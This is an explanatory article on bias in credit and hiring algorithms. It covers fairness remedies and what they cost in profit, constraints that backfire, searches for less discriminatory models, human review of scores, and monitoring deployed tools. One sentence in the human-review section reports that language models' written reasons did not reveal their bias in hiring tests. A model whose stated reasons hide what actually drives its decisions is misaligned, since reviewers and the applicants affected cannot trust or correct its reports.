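These programmes had a fixed number of places, and giving one to someone who didn't need it wasted only that place. A lender can lose much more on a bad loan. US laws on credit and employment also forbid explicit use of race or sex in a prediction or a cut-off, as Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) explain in *Fairness May Backfire*. The rules can be looser in medicine, where sex may be relevant to a diagnosis.

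A firm can use data on race or sex to test a model that applies the same rule to every applicant. The law is less clear on training methods that use this data but leave it out of the finished model, so a firm should get legal advice before using one.

### What fairness costs a lender

Kozodoi and colleagues tested their eight remedies on seven sets of credit records, each containing from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants, and compared people under 25 with everyone else. All eight remedies reduced average profit, and three also widened the gap in error rates. The table shows four of the eight.

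| Remedy | Change in profit | Change in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | −4% | 9% narrower |
| Reweighing | −23% | 61% narrower |
| Reversing close decisions | −31% | 75% narrower |
| Cut-offs meant to equalise error rates | −60% | 11% wider |

Reversing close decisions means approving younger applicants and refusing older ones when their scores are near the cut-off. This method narrowed the gap the most, but it uses each applicant's group to make the decision, which US law restricts.

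More encouragingly, the study found that a lender could bring the gap below 0.2 for an average of 4.9% of profit, although removing it completely would cost more than 35%. But a gap of 0.2 is still large. For example, a lender would have a gap of that size if it approved 80% of older applicants who would repay but only 60% of younger ones, with the same 20-point difference among applicants who would default. Kozodoi and colleagues also used the test results to find the cheapest options, whereas a lender has to choose before it knows how a model will perform. The profits are estimates based on assumed returns and losses.

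### How both groups can end up worse off

The calculations so far hold fixed the effort a firm puts into its model, whatever the rules are. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, let that effort vary. In their theoretical model, a firm pays to make its algorithm more accurate, and the algorithm is better at separating good from bad applicants in one group than in the other. They compared equal treatment, which applies one cut-off to everyone, with equal opportunity, which requires the firm to approve the same share of good applicants from each group.

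An invented example shows how equal opportunity can backfire. Better data would cost a lender $100,000 a year. With one cut-off for both groups, the data would raise its profit by $120,000 before that cost, so it buys the data and approves 80% of good applicants in group A and 60% in group B. Under equal opportunity, it would have to replace some safer applicants from A with riskier ones from B. The data would then add only $90,000, so the lender doesn't buy it. With a less accurate model and a high risk of losses, it becomes cautious and approves 50% of good applicants in each group, which leaves both groups worse off.

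Fu and colleagues show that this can happen when lending is risky, not that it usually does. In their model, the firm always invests less under equal opportunity, but the protected group doesn't always lose. A real lender might respond differently, because having to approve more people with thin files would give it more reason to pay for data that shows which of them will repay.

Yang and colleagues found that a fairness constraint can also leave both groups worse off, even with the best possible model. They proved that if the firm is allowed to use group membership, the constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate on the measure being equalised, such as its approval rate. If the firm is not allowed to use it, both groups' rates can fall or both can rise.

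Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and wants equal approval rates without using sex as an input. It could become stricter with people who have a typically male work history. If 15 men and 5 women with that history are just above the cut-off, refusing them leaves 45 approvals for each sex. Or it could become more lenient with people who have a typically female work history. If 15 women and 5 men with that history are just below the cut-off, approving them gives 65 approvals for each sex. Which option costs the lender less depends on who is near the cut-off, so the lender should look at approvals in each group as well as the gap between them.

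A higher approval rate can also hurt some of the people approved. Yang and colleagues show that when a firm lowers the cut-off for one group, the share of that group's approved members who repay falls or stays the same.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls predictive multiplicity. If each of two models misjudges 200 of 1,000 applicants, one may make most of its mistakes about women and the other may spread them evenly. A firm can use this to look for a less discriminatory alternative before a rejected applicant finds one for a court case:

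1. Fix the target, the data and the lowest acceptable accuracy.
2. Train many models, varying the random starting point, the sample of records, the inputs or the type of algorithm.
3. Discard models that are not accurate enough.
4. Compare the remaining models' gaps on records that none of them used in training.
5. Test the chosen model again on fresh records.

The last step matters because the best result in a long search is partly luck. Suppose 60 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and the test measures each one with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 5.4 points on average.

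Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old records, plus everyone who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for lending. They conclude that a court has to consider whether a proposed alternative is reasonable as well as its measured results, for example by comparing its complexity with that of the original model. In their own tests, they sometimes reduced the gap on new data without reducing performance.

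Critics of these searches say they could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that a firm stop when the expected benefit of one more model is below its cost. If a model costs $200 to train, and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, it should stop when another model would reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points on average. The firm cannot know this average, so the researchers show how to calculate an upper limit on it. On credit and housing data, improvements fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

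For many firms, then, the search is cheap. But the firm decides what a smaller gap is worth, so a firm that places almost no value on reducing the gap can stop searching almost immediately. The rule also covers only the kind of model the firm chose to retrain. In the Johnson County programme, every model had a significant gap before the researchers adjusted the cut-offs, so choosing among those models would still have left one.

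*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists. The null hypothesis is that none does, so a firm that passes has not proved that there is no better alternative, especially if it has little data.

### Choosing between three models

Suppose a lender's search produces three models. The lender tests them on 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. In total, 1,800 of the applicants would repay a loan. Each model approves 1,400 applicants. The lender earns $50 on each repaid loan and loses $450 on each default.

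| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, groups A and B | 800 and 600 | 770 and 630 | 720 and 680 |
| Defaults | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Profit | $50,000 | $49,000 | $45,000 |

Model 3 is only one percentage point less accurate than Model 1, a difference that Rodolfa and colleagues would consider negligible, but this lender's profit is 10% lower with Model 3. Accuracy gives equal weight to a wrongly refused customer and a default, although the default costs the lender nine times as much. A lender should therefore compare models on profit as well.

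A data scientist who ranks the models by accuracy will pick Model 1 without anyone having decided whether 30 more loans to group B are worth $1,000. The choice should belong to an executive responsible for both profit and legal risk, with advice from the data scientists and a lawyer. The choice is easier to defend if the executive sets a limit on the cost before seeing the results. With a limit of 3% of profit, the lender would choose Model 2, which costs 2%.

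The law does not set a clear limit on how much extra cost a firm must accept to reduce bias. Hays and colleagues report that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. The lender should keep a record of all three models and the reasons for its choice. If it keeps Model 1, a future plaintiff could also use that record to show that the lender knew about Model 2.

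Applicants have no say in this decision. Both models approve the same total number of loans, but Model 2 refuses 30 people from group A whom Model 1 would have approved. An executive who looks only at the impact ratio may overlook these 30 people.

### Changing how the firm uses the score

Sometimes the firm can keep the model but give it a smaller role. A lender could let the model approve applicants but not refuse them, and send everyone below the cut-off to a loan officer. An employer could use a score to decide whom to interview first, as long as it interviews everyone who is qualified. These changes are quick to make and don't require data on anyone's race or sex. They fail if the officer always agrees with the model, or if the employer fills the job before it reaches the end of the list.

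A firm should withdraw a tool if it can't find a valid target, can't get the data to test for bias, or can't reduce a serious harm. An employer that goes back to human recruiters should measure the recruiters' selection rates too.

### Do people correct a biased algorithm?

Letting a person make the final decision is a common safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. The doctors in the hospital study corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. People may also fail to notice bias in the data. *Understanding and Addressing Algorithmic Bias* (Partida, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which an algorithm learned to associate race with emotion because its training data contained too many happy white faces. In three experiments, most participants did not notice the problem.

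A field experiment on lending had a better result. Tian Lu of Arizona State University told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that some loan evaluators could see the main reasons for the algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Those who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, typically when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without a significant rise in approved borrowers who defaulted.

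Officers need to choose carefully which decisions to reverse, because a good algorithm is usually right. If it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, an officer who reverses 50 decisions at random will correct about five mistakes and create about 45. If 30 of the 50 reversed decisions were wrong, the officer will correct 30 mistakes and create 20. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse, so a firm should not simply tell its staff to be sceptical.

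Lu describes the decisions as fairer because fewer good borrowers were refused, but this doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If officers approve 18 good applicants from group A and two from group B who would otherwise have been refused, there are fewer wrongful refusals but the gap may grow. The interview gives no figures for the improvement. The method may also work less well with language models, whose written reasons did not reveal their bias in the hiring tests.

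A firm can test how well its staff review works by slipping cases with known mistakes into the normal workload, with equal numbers from each group, and counting how many the staff catch.

### Does managing bias make customers more valuable?

Akter's research group has argued since 2021 that managers need special capabilities to deal with bias. In *Advancing algorithmic bias management capabilities in AI-driven marketing analytics research*, Akter, Sultana and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether those capabilities benefit a firm. They surveyed 200 analytics staff and 200 customers of one large Australian bank. They report that three capabilities, for managing bias in data, models and deployment, explain 57% of the variance in customer equity, which normally means the total lifetime value of a firm's customers.

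The survey did not measure bias. Its questions about data cover whether a dataset is complete, accurate and "well laid out", and those about models cover whether they are reliable and flexible. The questions about deployment are about trust in the bank, such as whether it keeps its commitments. None is about whether results differ between groups, such as women and men. A bank could score highly on every question while refusing good borrowers from one group twice as often as those from another.

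Customers in the study rated statements such as "I feel at home with this bank" on a seven-point scale. The study did not examine what they spent or how long they stayed, so it did not measure their lifetime value either.

The 57% is also hard to explain. To calculate it, the researchers needed to pair each customer's answers with a set of answers about the bank's capabilities. They say that staff answered the questions about capabilities and customers answered those about customer equity, but they do not describe any way of matching staff with customers. If they made 200 pairs at random, three capabilities would explain about 1.5% of the variance on average. A sensible match would also be difficult to make, because all the customers used the same bank and no single analyst was responsible for any one of them.

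One possible explanation is that customers answered some of the questions about capabilities. "The bank has good intentions towards me" reads like a question for customers, although Akter and colleagues list it among the questions for staff. If customers answered both parts, the result would mainly show that people who trust their bank also like it.

A better test would use several banks or branches that reduce bias at different times. Researchers would measure refusals and prices by group before and after each change, then track how many customers stay and what they spend. Until someone does this, a bank has no good evidence that managing bias raises the value of its customers.

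### What to ask a vendor and what to monitor

Buyers can't assume that a tool will help them find bias. Narayanan examined eight products that let people with little data science training build their own models, using hiring data. Most gave users little control over fairness, few could monitor bias after launch, and many kept no record of changes made to improve fairness. A buyer should therefore ask for the following before signing:

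- The exact target variable, and who recorded its values.
- Selection and error rates by group for similar jobs or loans, at the cut-off the buyer will use, with the number of people behind each rate.
- The other models the vendor considered, with their accuracy and gaps, and the reason for its choice.
- The reasons behind individual scores, in a form that staff can check against the file.
- Access to all scores and inputs, including those of rejected applicants, for the buyer's own tests.
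- Notice before any change to the model, and the right to keep the old version until the buyer has tested the new one.

A vendor that can't provide results by group may never have tested for bias. If the vendor has no customers yet, the buyer can run the tool in the background on its own applicants before relying on it.

After launch, the deployer should track complaints, selection rates by group at each stage, and how often staff overrule the tool and in whose favour. Once outcomes are known, it should compare them with the predictions for each group. It should also check whether the mix of applicants has changed, because a model trained on experienced workers may do badly when a firm starts hiring graduates.

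Small firms have to wait for enough data. If a tool recommends 24 of 40 applicants from group A and 9 of 20 from group B every month, the gap becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level (z above 1.96) only after four months of combined data. If a firm instead tests each month separately at that level, a fair tool has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 tests. A sensible rule is to investigate after one bad month but require a longer run of data before concluding that the tool is biased.

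The deployer should decide before launch who will receive these results and who can switch the tool off. The person who can switch it off should not also have a target for the number of applications it processes.
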